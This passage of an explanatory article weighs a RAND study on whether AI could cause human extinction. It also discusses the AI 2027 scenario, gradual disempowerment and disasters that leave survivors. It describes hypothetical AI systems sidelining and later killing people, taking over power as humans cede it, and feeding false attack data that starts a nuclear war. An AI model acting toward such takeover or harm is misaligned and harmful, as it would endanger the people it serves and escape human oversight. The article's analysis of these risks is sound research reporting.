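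Conquest might also be unnecessary. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to society, told the Los Angeles Times that "we are handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates the economy. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI systems first push people aside and kill them only later, once they have become an inconvenience, which is the same order the Observatory gives. If people hand over power, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI would not have to defeat every army, but people could change their minds along the way.

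### Present systems and future ones

The same disagreement came up in September 2026, when two journalists from MIT Technology Review's American edition answered subscribers' questions about extinction. MIT Technology Review also published the exchange in Japanese as *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* ("Will AI destroy humanity?"). According to Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, one contributor argued that there is no realistic path from present-day AI to everyone's death. Another was more cautious and pointed to developments that people had once dismissed as speculative.

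Both claims can be right, because the first is about today's systems and the second is about how long the first will stay true. The caution is weak evidence by itself, since people have also been right to dismiss many speculative dangers. Time may also weaken some of the RAND team's obstacles more than others. Better AI wouldn't add warheads to the stockpile or make islands less remote. But AI depends on human workers because of the limits of present technology, which companies are spending heavily to overcome.

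### Disasters that leave survivors

Newspapers have sometimes made the RAND report sound more reassuring than it is. The Los Angeles Times column says the authors thought extinction threats should probably be ruled out, but Vermeer himself calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat and says it is "not absurd" to suggest AI could one day kill everyone.

Even a firm finding that AI couldn't cause extinction would leave almost any other disaster possible. An attack that killed 99.99% of people would not disprove the RAND team's hypothesis, and a nuclear war that killed a billion would be consistent with everything the team concluded.

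A disaster that kills a hundred million people requires much less than extinction does. An attacker doesn't have to find the last survivors, so it doesn't have to keep its machines running after society collapses, and nobody has to want humanity dead. False data showing that a country was under attack might be enough to start a nuclear war, if the country's leaders believed the data and the safeguards failed. We therefore can't use the report's list of four requirements to judge how likely AI is to cause a hundred million deaths, because an AI could lack two of them and still kill that many people.

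A collapse could also lead to extinction later. The authors warn that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first disaster to rebuild. Collapse and extinction are therefore less distinct than the team's original question suggests.

Other RAND work covers harms that this report left out. RAND (2024) assessed global catastrophic risks such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts, with Lathrop working on AI and Moon on nuclear war. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux describes AI as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens institutions and makes it harder to respond to threats such as a pandemic. Jonathan Welburn's worst case is a collapse caused by concentrated wealth and power. He expects the collapse to be temporary but to harm people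 for generations. Jeff Alstott worries that AI could give bad actors the knowledge to bring back smallpox. None of these three scenarios requires AI to kill everyone or have goals of its own.

Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear stockpiles, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. These measures would also help against smaller disasters. He opposes halting AI development because he thinks people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid a catastrophe that is possible but highly uncertain. A decision about a halt also has to consider disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people, and his team didn't estimate how likely those are.
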